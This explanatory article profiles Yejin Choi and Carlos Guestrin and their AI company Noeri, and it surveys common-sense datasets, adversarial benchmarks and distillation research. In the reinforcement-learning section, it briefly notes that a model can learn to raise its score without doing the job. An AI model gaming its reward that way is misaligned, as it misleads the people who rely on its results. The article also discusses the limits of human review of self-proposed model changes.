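# Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin: the research behind Noeri

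## Two careers and the company they led to

Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin are professors of computer science at Stanford University and the co-founders and co-chief executives of Noeri, an artificial-intelligence (AI) company that launched on 16 November 2026 with $110 million from investors. Choi works mainly on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and is best known for trying to give machines common sense. Guestrin is best known for software that other people use for machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Noeri helps businesses and scientific teams build their own AI systems. It is betting that many small, specialised AIs that keep learning can do better for their users than one large general model.

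Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, led the investment round, joined by Madrona Venture Group, Kindred Ventures, Wing Venture Capital and NEA. The chipmaker Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the data company Snowflake also invested as strategic investors, meaning that they have a commercial interest in the product as well as in the shares. Noeri did not disclose its valuation. Dina (2026) writes in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that the two professors founded the company this year. Kim (2026) gives the month as May in *Noeri AI*, which would make Noeri about six months old at its launch.

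The product works on AI that a customer already uses or wants to use for a task. According to Dina, it analyzes the company's data and workflows, then changes the system's written instructions, tools, choice of model for each step and, where worthwhile, the models themselves. For an insurer that uses AI to sort claims, it might propose a clearer instruction on what counts as water damage, a search tool for old policy documents, or a cheaper model for the easy claims. If there were enough claims to justify the expense, it might also propose training a small model on the insurer's own files. Each proposal comes with an explanation, and a person at the company approves or rejects it, much as programmers review one another's code before it goes into use.

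Customers keep their data and the workflows and models they build. Noeri also wants to sell scientists AI that would form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, for instance in the search for new molecules and proteins. Choi says part of the idea came from a project with a Stanford microbiology and immunology team that wanted cheaper ways to use OpenAI's models.

Noeri lists its locations as Palo Alto and Zurich on its homepage, *The plural of intelligence*, and says its name is the plural of "noerus", a word for intelligent. Besides the two chief executives, the founding team listed there consists of Andreas Krause, Avery Frankenberg, Charlie Maalouf, Danqi Chen, Jaehun Jung, Jenn Lu Bronzo, Jiacheng Liu, Jonas Hübotter, Jonathan Thomm, Josh Ford, Karla Vega, Pan Lu, Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, Thomas Kleine Buening, Vivek Raghuram, Ximing Lu and Yuda Song.

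### Yejin Choi

Choi was born in South Korea in 1977 and took her first degree, in computer science, at Seoul National University. In Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi* (2025), an interview with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, she recalls working as a software developer for Microsoft in Seattle around 2000 and then wanting to do something riskier. She chose a doctorate in natural language processing, which many people advised her against because AI was not yet a popular field. She studied at Cornell University under Claire Cardie and finished in 2010 with a thesis on opinion analysis, in which a program works out from the wording of a text who holds which opinion about what.

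She went from Cornell to Stony Brook University in New York State as an assistant professor. In 2011 she, Cardie, Myle Ott and Jeffrey Hancock published a method for telling fake hotel reviews from real ones by their language alone. Choi told Stanford HAI that a writer's use of pronouns, and the balance between nouns and adverbs, can be very good clues to whether a review is fake. During this period she also did research involving both text and images. She helped develop BabyTalk, a system that wrote simple descriptions of images, and in 2013 she shared the Marr Prize, a leading award in computer vision.

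Choi moved to the University of Washington in Seattle in 2014, and in 2018 she also joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory there. At that point she began working seriously on common sense, a problem that, by her account, people looked down on because earlier attempts had failed. She also did early work on racism and sexism in written text, and one of her studies found that film scripts give female characters less power than male ones. She received a MacArthur Fellowship (the "genius grant") in 2022, and *Time* named her one of the hundred most influential people in AI in 2023 and 2025.

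Sources differ on where Choi worked just before Stanford. Stanford HAI introduced her in January 2025 as arriving from Ai2 and the University of Washington. Kim writes that she went from the University of Washington to a senior research post at Nvidia, and then to Stanford. Noeri says she led research at both Ai2 and Nvidia but gives no dates. These accounts are compatible if the posts overlapped or followed each other closely, as is common among senior AI researchers. Stanford HAI and Kim both date her move to Stanford to 2025.

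In the same interview, Choi said that current models were too large and expensive, and that only a few technology companies could build them. She wanted to work on models that are "less data hungry and more computationally efficient". She also wanted to continue working on pluralistic alignment, the design of AI for people whose values and answers legitimately differ, an interest she traces to work with moral philosophers such as John Tasioulas of Oxford. Both are among the ideas behind Noeri, and she stated them publicly well over a year before the company existed.

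### Carlos Guestrin

Guestrin was born in Argentina in 1975, grew up in Brazil, and studied mechatronics engineering at the University of São Paulo. He then earned a doctorate at Stanford under Daphne Koller. His thesis was on planning under uncertainty, which is how a program should choose actions when their results are uncertain and the number of possible situations is enormous. After a period at Intel Research, he became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004.

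At Carnegie Mellon, Guestrin and his students began GraphLab, a system for running machine learning on data too large for simpler tools. He later turned the project into a company, eventually named Turi. In 2012 he moved to the University of Washington. Apple bought Turi in 2016, and Guestrin became Apple's senior director of machine learning and AI while remaining on the university's faculty. That same year, he and Tianqi Chen published XGBoost, a program that makes predictions by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. It became one of the most widely used tools in the field. He also helped develop LIME, a method for explaining why a model made a particular prediction. Stanford hired him in 2021, and he now directs the Stanford AI Lab.

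Guestrin won the Computers and Thought Award, a major prize for younger AI researchers, in 2009, and the US National Academy of Engineering elected him a member in 2024. Noeri says that it is his seventh startup and that he has won sixteen best-paper and test-of-time awards. Test-of-time awards go to papers that still matter a decade or so later.

Guestrin's biography on Noeri's homepage lists XGBoost as a credential, without suggesting that the product uses it. It describes his research on continual learning (learning that continues after a system has been put to use) as "the heart of Noeri", so the company itself asserts that link. Any link from GraphLab, XGBoost or LIME to the product is an inference that needs support from the work itself.

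Choi and Guestrin overlapped at the University of Washington, where Guestrin was on the faculty from 2012 to 2021 and Choi arrived in 2014, and they later founded Noeri together at Stanford. Wheatley (2026), in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems*, writes that they spent years developing self-improving systems at Washington before they moved to Stanford. That claim is unconfirmed. During those years Choi became known for work on common sense and Guestrin for work on general-purpose software, and neither founder's biography on Noeri's site mentions a joint project in Seattle.

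### How these systems learn

Noeri's plan is hard to state without a few technical terms, all of which come back later.

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. To write, it picks one of them, adds it to the text and starts again. What probabilities come out depends on a very large set of numbers inside the model, its parameters (also called weights), and training is the process that sets them. For each stretch of real text, the training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty:

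penalty = −log *p*

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. The model learns the rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of Peru to the extent that they help it predict, without anyone writing them in.

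A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which largely determines what it costs to run. A standard model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce one token, so a model with 8 billion parameters does about a fiftieth of the arithmetic of one with 400 billion. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, which narrows the gap. A difference of this size is noticeable to a company that processes millions of documents a month with a model.

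Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a particular job. The insurer in the example above might train a general model further on ten thousand past claims and its staff's decisions on them. This requires examples of good answers, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to score answers. The model tries a task several times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training program changes the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits work in which a good result is easy to recognise but hard to write out in advance, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. However, the results depend heavily on the scoring, because a model can learn to raise its score without doing the job.

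The makers of an open-weight model publish its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and retrain it. A closed model's parameters are kept private, and its owner sells access over the internet. Customers can change their instructions to a closed model, give it tools and decide when to use it, but the owner decides how far they can retrain it, and they cannot keep it if they leave. Noeri's system works with both kinds.

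An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and checks the result of each step before choosing the next. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare models. A good score on a public benchmark may be a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular company's work, so Noeri offers to measure quality and cost on each customer's own traffic.

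### Noeri's bet

Noeri's plan has a clear structure that can be summarized in five premises, although the company has not set out its reasoning as a formal argument. Its homepage is marketing, and much of the rest comes from interviews. Four of the premises are based on Noeri's own published words, and the one on human approval comes from press accounts of the product.

Premise 1: A small model trained for one job can match a large general one on that job, at lower cost.

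Guestrin describes the choice companies face today as a curve, on which they either pay more for the best model or accept worse results from a cheaper one. Premise 1 is, in effect, that a customer can avoid this trade-off by giving up generality. The claims-sorting model need not write poetry or prove theorems, so its owner should not have to pay for a model that can. On its homepage, Noeri promises that a customer's AI will train its own models, "so each part of the job runs on the model that does it best". It frames its research programme more carefully, as a question: "How little data and compute does it take to master a domain?" The premise depends on how small models compare with large ones, which keep improving and getting cheaper, so a small model that matches this year's best may not match next year's.

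Premise 2: Instructions, tools and the choice of model can be tuned automatically, even by a small model.

Skilled people currently do most of this tuning by hand, rewording an instruction, trying it on some examples and rewording it again. Kim quotes Choi complaining that the know-how for developing AI sits with a very small number of experts. If a program can do the experts' work, an ordinary company can have a well-tuned system without hiring them. Noeri asks whether "the craft of building AI" can itself be learned, and tells customers that their AI "refines its skills, tools and orchestration as it works". Orchestration means deciding which model or tool handles each step. The words "even by a small model" are there because of cost. If only the most expensive models could do the tuning, paying for them would use up much of the saving. If premise 2 is true but premise 1 is false, Noeri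 would still have a business helping customers use other companies' large models well, though a less ambitious one than it describes.

Premise 3: A deployed system can keep learning without losing what it knew.

Most models stop learning when their training ends, so they repeat their mistakes unless somebody changes their instructions or retrains them. Noeri offers an alternative in which "every task, failure and correction becomes a lesson." But training a model on something new can damage its existing abilities, because the same parameters hold everything it has learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. On the page that quotation comes from, Noeri also lists how AI can "keep learning after deployment without forgetting" as an open research question. A model can keep learning without changes to its parameters, for example by adding notes to its instructions or saving a useful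 tool for later. How demanding premise 3 is depends heavily on how much Noeri relies on these safer methods and how much on retraining.

Premise 4: People can judge the changes it proposes.

The homepage invites customers to "let it self-improve" and does not mention that a person approves the changes. Dina and Wheatley both describe this approval and compare it to code review. The comparison fits changes to instructions, because a reviewer can read the old and new versions side by side, as a programmer would with code. It fits a retrained model less well, because the change consists of millions or billions of slightly different numbers that nobody can review this way. The reviewer then has only the explanation that comes with the proposal and whatever tests someone has run. Meaningful approval therefore requires accurate explanations, tests that cover what matters, and a reviewer with the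 time and knowledge to reject a proposal, even when there are 200 in a month.

Premise 5: Many specialised AIs owned by their users serve them better than one central AI.

This is the premise that gave the company its name. The alternative, as Noeri describes it, is a single superintelligence in the hands of a few, "whose blind spots become the world's blind spots". In September 2026, two months before the launch, Guestrin similarly told a conference held by Madrona, one of Noeri's investors, that one or two companies cannot be left in control of the future of intelligence. This argument contains two claims, one about performance and one about control. The first is that a variety of AIs, built by people who know their own problems, will find answers and catch errors that a single system would miss. Accuracy tests can provide evidence about that claim but almost none about the second, which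 could hold even if the first is false. A hospital, for example, might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that it owns to a stronger one whose supplier can change the terms or withdraw it.

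## Common sense: the knowledge Choi tried to give machines

Even narrow jobs draw on knowledge that nobody would put in a job description. This complicates Premise 1, which assumes that a model for one job can do without most of a general model's knowledge. A homeowner might write in an insurance claim that a tree crashed through the roof and that they had to get it removed. A model that sorts claims has to work out that "it" means the tree. If the homeowner had written "repaired" instead, "it" would mean the roof. Insurance manuals don't explain this, because their readers already know it.

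Commonsense knowledge is what most people know about everyday objects, events and each other, and can therefore leave unsaid. If Ann makes Ben's coffee, most people would assume that she put coffee in the filter first, that she wanted to be helpful and that Ben will be grateful. This differs from the facts in an encyclopedia, such as where coffee grows and how much caffeine its seeds contain. It also differs from logical deduction, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If either Ann or Carl made the coffee, and Carl did not, then Ann did. Ben's gratitude is only likely, so someone with common sense would assume it but drop the assumption on learning that he gave up coffee last week.

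Choi told Stanford HAI that AI models have to understand "the unspoken rules about how the world works" to be truly helpful. She thought the field's earlier failures proved little, since researchers now had far more data and computing power. In its first large attempt, her group had people write the rules down.

### ATOMIC and COMET

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built *ATOMIC*, a collection of if-then statements about everyday events. They asked people for these statements instead of looking for them in existing text, because writers report what is unusual and skip what is obvious, a problem known as reporting bias. A novelist may mention that Ann made coffee but will rarely add that she needed a filter.

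The researchers took about 24,000 short descriptions of events from stories, books, and lists of common phrases and idioms. They replaced people's names with PersonX and PersonY so each entry would apply to anyone. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then answered questions about each event in their own words. Up to three workers answered each question, and each could give up to four answers. The questions covered nine relations, shown below with sample answers. The three answers with an asterisk are for the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and the rest are for "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee".

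| Relation | Question | An answer in ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Why did X do it? | X wanted to be helpful |
| Need | What did X have to do first? | X needs to put the coffee in the filter |
| Attribute | What does this suggest about X? | X is helpful |
| X's reaction | How does X feel? | X feels good* |
| X's next wish | What does X want to do next? | X adds cream and sugar |
| Effect on X | What happens to X? | X gets thanked |
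| Others' reaction | How do others feel? | Y is grateful |
| Others' next wish | What do others want to do next? | Y compliments X back* |
| Effect on others | What happens to others? | Y smiles* |

The finished collection has 877,108 entries. Other workers checked a sample and accepted 86.2% of the answers, so about one in seven seemed wrong to someone else even though a person had written it as common sense. Some of these rejections presumably reflect carelessness and others honest disagreement. Sap and colleagues treat the answers as a range of likely inferences, with no single correct one.

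Even a very long list of this kind will lack most of the situations people meet. ATOMIC covers making someone's coffee but may have nothing on refilling a colleague's flask with soup. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this problem by training a language model to write new entries. They took OpenAI's first GPT model, which had about 117 million parameters and was already trained on a large collection of books, and fine-tuned it on 710,000 ATOMIC entries. The model received an event and a relation and had to produce the answer one token at a time. Training used the usual penalty, summed over the tokens of the answer.

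After training, the model could take an event that was missing from ATOMIC and fill in all nine relations. The researchers tested it on 100 such events, with five workers judging each output. The workers accepted 77.5% of the model's single best answers, compared with 86.2% of the entries people had written. When the model had to give ten answers to each question, the share fell to 56.5%, still above the 47.9% of the best earlier system. Workers accepted 92.2% of its best answers about how X would feel, its strongest relation, where there are fairly few emotions to choose from. They accepted only 53.0% about what would happen to X, its weakest, where the possibilities are almost unlimited.

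Two of the comparisons in *COMET* matter for Noeri. When Bosselut and colleagues trained the same model on ATOMIC alone, without the earlier training on books, its score on the ten-answer test dropped from 56.5% to 49.5%. Training on books had therefore taught the model something about everyday life that the hand-written entries had not. They also trained the model on different amounts of ATOMIC. On a measure of word overlap with human answers, it scored 14.3 with all of the roughly 710,000 entries, 12.7 with about 70,000 and 5.1 with about 7,000. A tenth of the entries was therefore enough to reach most of the full score, but a hundredth was far too few for a model of that generation.

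Choi and her colleagues later reused ATOMIC's format to extract common-sense knowledge from a large model and train a smaller one on it. They took a related approach to moral judgements in a system called Delphi.

### Tests without shortcuts

Researchers testing a model for common sense need questions that it can't answer without it, and these are surprisingly hard to write. Suppose a test describes Ann pouring hot water over ground coffee and offers four continuations, one real and three written by a machine. If the machine has an odd style, a model can learn to pick the ending that sounds human without using the description at all.

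Adversarial filtering removes such clues by using one model to find the questions or answers that contain them. In *SWAG* (2018), a test of predicting what happens next in a video, the filter was a set of simple models that looked only at style. The researchers kept replacing the wrong endings that these models recognised until the models' accuracy fell from 60% to nearly 25%, the score expected from guessing. Within months, Google's language model BERT scored over 86% on the test, close to the human score of 88%.

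Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done it. They hid the beginning of each story and trained BERT on the endings alone, and it still chose correctly 74.8% of the time. When they kept the beginning but scrambled the words of the endings, its accuracy fell by less than ten points. With the beginning gone and the words scrambled, it was still right 60.4% of the time. BERT was mostly detecting the style of the machine that had written the wrong endings. The researchers concluded that models like it were "rapid surface learners", and built a harder test in six steps:

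1. They took passages from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, along with the real continuation of each.
2. They had GPT, a better writer than the model behind *SWAG*, produce many false continuations.
3. They split the passages at random and trained a large version of BERT on one part to tell real endings from false ones.
4. In the other part, they replaced the false endings that BERT spotted easily with ones that it found harder.
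5. They repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.
6. They showed the results to people and replaced any false ending that people found believable.

One false ending that survived the filter tells drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People answered 95.6% of the HellaSwag questions correctly, while BERT-Large, the best model at the time, answered 47.3% correctly. Other models also did badly, even though the filter had not used them. One fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag.

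WinoGrande applies the idea to pronouns. It descends from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems that come in pairs. In a pair of this kind, Ann pours coffee from the pot into the mug until it is full, so "it" means the mug, or until it is empty, so "it" means the pot. Because only one word changes, counting which words tend to go together should not help. But by 2019 models were getting about 90% on versions of the challenge. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that many problems contained clues their writers had missed. In one problem, lions eat zebras because "they" are predators, and a model could choose the lions just because "predators" often appears near "lions".

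They had crowd workers write 77,000 new questions and kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear and free of obvious word associations. They then applied a filter called AFLITE. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a piece of text. In each round, the researchers trained 64 very simple classifiers on different random samples of the embeddings and tested each classifier on the questions outside its sample. Every question got a score:

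score = correct predictions ÷ all predictions for that question

If such crude classifiers answered a question correctly at least 75% of the time, the embedding probably revealed the answer. The researchers discarded up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions and began another round. In one discarded question, William climbed beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones "because he was very weak". A model could answer it by matching the negative word to the person in the negative role, without knowing anything about climbing.

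The filter left 12,282 questions. People scored 94.0% on them, while the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many training examples they had.

Scores are low at release partly because the filter throws out whatever the models of the day find easy. Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human level on HellaSwag would take a billion hours on a graphics chip of the time, or more than 100,000 years on one chip, unless algorithms improved. Both algorithms and hardware improved, and in March 2023, less than four years later, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, practically the human score. WinoGrande remained a little harder. *WinoWhat* (2025) gives scores of 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. HellaSwag can no longer separate the strongest models from people, so newer tests are needed to measure the present state of machine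 common sense.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) says that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". It also objects that many of the filtered questions are not true Winograd problems, because AFLITE often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. It says slightly more than half of the questions are unpaired, while Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third are. By either figure, many questions lack the protection that the pairs were meant to give.

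### Problems with many steps

Choi's group also used long multiplication, which is not a common-sense task, to examine the same suspicion that models recognise familiar pieces of a problem without knowing how to solve it. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose three kinds of problem that they could make gradually harder. The first was multiplying numbers with more and more digits. The second was logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. In the third, the solver picks numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking any two that are next to each other. Ximing Lu, one of the lead authors, is now on Noeri's founding team.

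GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 4% with four-digit numbers and to about zero with five-digit numbers. It also did worse on the puzzles when they had more houses and clues.

The researchers drew each solution as a graph, with intermediate results as points and arrows showing which results depend on which. Models tended to succeed when the same pieces of the graph had appeared in their training data, and to fail when they had to combine familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications did not solve this problem. The model became almost perfect at multiplications of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones.

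The paper also argues mathematically that errors build up. In the simplest case, if a model gets each step right with probability *p* and nothing corrects its mistakes, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, it gets a fifty-step problem right about 36% of the time.

Reasoning models have since overturned much of the pessimism this prompted. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The models can check an intermediate result and go back, so a mistake no longer has to spoil everything after it, and many can hand arithmetic to a program. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) begins its account of current models with gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress, made with the help of AI, on the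 Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Language models can now carry out long chains of exact reasoning. The formula still holds wherever mistakes go uncorrected, for example when a company saves money by having a small model answer at once. Checking uses extra tokens, which reduces the saving claimed in premise 1.

### Did scale supply common sense?

Many researchers now think that it did, and that ATOMIC was an attempt to supply by hand what models would soon absorb from enough text. The HellaSwag scores support this view, since GPT-4 reached human level without a separate store of if-then rules. So does *COMET*, in which training on books improved the model's answers. Reporting bias was a weaker obstacle than Sap and colleagues had feared, perhaps because in a large enough body of text someone eventually mentions the filter. But the quantity of text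 was not the only cause. Developers also train their models on answers that people have written or rated, so some human common sense still goes in by hand.

SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 written trick questions and everyday puzzles, shows the same trend. Its makers designed it so that people without special knowledge would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable, from the AI company Anthropic, scored 81.9%. The makers have now crossed out their statement that people outperform every model. Nine people are too few to show whether the two-point gap is real, but people no longer have the large lead they once had on such tests.

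The opposing view is that models still fail on easy questions and that nobody can predict which ones. These two claims need separate evidence, because a company can plan around failures it can foresee.

The failures may be predictable. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and models on 160 questions about the likeliest explanation of something. (If Ben's coffee is untouched an hour later, did he forget it, or did someone steal the cup?) People averaged 82.5% on the questions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, and 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on those it got wrong. The paper takes this as a sign that models reason about the questions and have not simply memorised the answers. Some of the questions may also have no clearly better answer, which would make them hard for people and models alike.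 Either way, a person who found a question hard would have had some warning that the model might fail.

Models also resemble each other. *CogGym* (2026) runs them through published psychology experiments and measures how closely their judgements match people's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, and both were far from matching people as well as people match each other. The models were overconfident, leaning towards one extreme where human participants gave graded answers, such as that Ben will probably be grateful. This is different from getting a question wrong, but customers probably won't avoid the problem by switching from one large supplier to another.

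*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published on 24 November 2026, is the most direct test of the claim about easy questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. The questions had to be simple to explain and easy for people, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. One question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

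Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Repetition alone would explain much of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But even on single tries, a business with a million claims a year would have 30,000 mistakes at 97% accuracy.

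Like HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the exam selects for difficulty, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. A question could start a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which excluded questions that all five reliably got right. The exam also mainly tests abilities other than common sense. Only 16 of the 544 prompts come under commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a model that miscounts steaming mugs may still know that fresh coffee steams.

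On this evidence, the first side is mostly right about knowledge. The best models have the common sense that ATOMIC was built to record, at least as far as text can test it. The second side is right that a model can have this knowledge without using it every time, and consistent use is what a business pays for.

### What a specialist still needs

Noeri mentions commonsense reasoning only as a stage in Choi's career, so any connection between these papers and premise 1 is an inference. The WinoGrande scores offer the premise some support. RoBERTa, which has about 355 million parameters, scored 79.1% in 2019 after training on some 40,000 WinoGrande questions. Meta's general model Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, about 200 times as many, but scored only 80.2% four years later, according to *WinoWhat*. UNICORN, which was also trained specially for commonsense questions, still beats GPT-4's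 87.5%. These comparisons are rough because researchers used different portions of the test, but a difference of a point or two matters little when the models differ so much in size.

A specialist can start from a model that already has common sense, as COMET did, so it does not have to learn it from a company's files. Of the dozen models that Kelly and colleagues chart in *Humanity's First Exam*, the worst scored 18.6% on the strict measure, but all scored at least 98.5% on a lenient measure that gives credit for a single success. The weaker models could do the tasks, but not reliably. This is somewhat encouraging, because making a model consistent at one job looks more manageable than teaching it how the world works. However, the exam covered general models, so it cannot show whether specialised training would achieve that consistency.

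A specialist model may learn shortcuts in its training data instead of the task. BERT scored 86.7% after training on *SWAG*, and the result looked sound because the test questions were new to the model and came from the same source as its training data. When Zellers and colleagues gave the *SWAG*-trained model the *HellaSwag* questions, which pose the same task with better-disguised wrong endings, it scored 34.6%. A claims model could similarly learn that claims written on a certain form are usually valid, and do well until the insurer changes the form. Noeri's promise to measure quality on a customer's own traffic is an improvement on public benchmarks, but last month's traffic contains the same shortcuts as the training data. To find them, someone has to write test cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

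## Distillation: passing a large model's skill to a small one

A specialist model learns its job from examples, and many companies have too few good ones. The insurer may hold ten thousand old claims but only a few hundred with a clear note on why someone approved or rejected them. Its staff could write more notes, but that would be slow and expensive. Alternatively, a large model could write the notes and the small model could learn from them, which researchers call distillation. Noeri itself makes the link to premise 1 when it says that it works on distillation as a way to "specialize efficiently".

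### Learning from a teacher's answers

In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. In the original version, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 70% chance of being valid, a 20% chance of needing an expert and a 10% chance of being invalid. A student that matches all three numbers learns that this was a fairly close call, which the bare answer "valid" would hide. The training program computes a penalty by adding up a term for every possible answer *y*:

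penalty = −Σ P_teacher(*y*) × log P_student(*y*)

This sum is easy to compute with three possible answers. When the answer is free text, *y* could be any string of words, and there are far too many to add up. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, use the fact that the sum equals the average of −log P_student(*y*) over answers drawn at random from the teacher. The teacher can therefore generate many texts, and the student can train on them with the usual next-token penalty. This works even with a closed model whose probabilities are hidden. However, a student trained only on the teacher's outputs gets no information about the teacher's confidence, as Meta's developer guide *Distillation* points out. Collecting several answers to the same question restores some of that information.

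Fine-tuning on human data uses the same training step as distillation, and the only difference is that people write the examples instead of a large model. Compression changes the large model itself so that it needs less computing power, for instance by rounding its parameters to fewer digits or deleting the ones that matter least. The compressed model keeps roughly the same range of skills. A distilled student is a separate model, and it can be far smaller because its makers choose which skills to pass on.

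### GPT-3 writes common sense

West and colleagues, a group that included Choi and Ximing Lu, wanted to know whether a machine could replace the crowd workers who had written ATOMIC's if-then statements. Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-3, and they worked in six steps:

1. The largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, invented events. Each request showed it ten numbered examples, drawn at random from 100 good ones in ATOMIC, and left the next number blank. It wrote 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written collection.
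2. A smaller version called Curie wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven relations, such as what X needed to do first or what might prevent the event. That meant nearly 12 million requests, which would have cost too much with the largest version. After the researchers removed duplicates and fragments, 6.46 million entries remained.
3. People judged 10,000 of these entries as acceptable or not.
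4. The researchers used those judgements to train a critic, a small language model that predicts whether a person would accept an entry.
5. They discarded the entries that the critic rated lowest.
6. They trained GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on what was left.

Workers accepted 78.5% of the machine's entries before filtering, compared with 86.8% of the human-written ones in a later edition of ATOMIC. Removing the worst fifth raised the machine's acceptance rate to 88.4%. The strictest filter raised it to 96.4% and still left 2.5 million entries, about four times as many as people had written for the same relations. Some of the rejected entries began with a strange event, such as X having a fire in the bath. Others contradicted themselves, such as one in which X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt.

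The strict filter was very wasteful. If 78.5% of the original entries were acceptable, there were about 5.1 million good ones, and only about 2.4 million of them survived. The student improved anyway. West and colleagues gave each model events from the human-written collection and asked workers to judge its inferences:

| Model | What it learned from | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No commonsense entries | 45.1% |
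| GPT-3 | Ten examples in its instructions | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | All machine-written entries | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Human-written entries | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | Machine-written entries, moderate filter | 82.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | Machine-written entries, strict filter | 87.5% |

The student model scored 14 points higher than its teacher and six points higher than a model trained on human-written entries. West and colleagues estimate that the machine-written entries cost about $6,000 and the human-written ones about $40,000, although there were more than ten times as many machine-written entries.

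The paper describes the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, which is true of the model that generated the events. But Curie generated the inferences, and the researchers tested GPT-3 "using the same generation method", so the 73.3% is probably Curie's score. Through the critic, the student also benefited from people's judgments of 10,000 entries, which GPT-3 did not. Without the critic, the student led by five points. This is still a striking result for premise 1, but it shows a small model beating a larger one that had not been specially trained for the task. An insurer choosing between a small specialist and a large general model would face the same comparison, unless it could also fine-tune the large one.

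Much larger gaps can close in the same way. After training on worked answers from the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter version can match or beat the larger model on some tests, if the larger model gets no examples of the task.

### A weak teacher and a strict filter

If the critic contributes so much to the result, the teacher may not need to be good. Jung, West and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization*. Their teacher was GPT-2 XL, which cannot paraphrase a sentence on request. Choi was the senior author, and two of her co-authors, Jaehun Jung and Ximing Lu, are now on Noeri's founding team.

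They noticed that a model can produce paraphrases without being asked to. Suppose a news report says that a café has run out of coffee, and GPT-2 XL writes the next sentence 100 times. One version might be "Staff expect a delivery on Friday" and another "More beans should arrive by the end of the week." The more the context limits what can sensibly come next, the more often two of the sentences mean the same thing.

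A batch of 100 sentences gives 9,900 ordered pairs, most of them useless. Jung and colleagues kept a pair only if a small checking model classified each sentence as implying the other. They then dropped pairs that shared too many words or had nearly the same grammar, since replacing a single word, such as "coffee" with "espresso", makes a weak paraphrase. Finally, they removed near-duplicates. They trained a student model with 770 million parameters on 400,000 of the surviving pairs, used it to paraphrase new sentences, filtered the results in the same way and trained it again on the paraphrases that remained.

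On a measure that rewards keeping the meaning while changing the words, the student scored slightly below ChatGPT on a set of news sentences (67.1 to 67.7) and a second general set (79.7 to 81.3), but slightly above it on scientific text (64.5 to 63.9). Six people rated 200 paraphrases from each model on a three-point scale. They found the student more faithful to the original (2.55 to 2.37) and a little less fluent (2.74 to 2.80).

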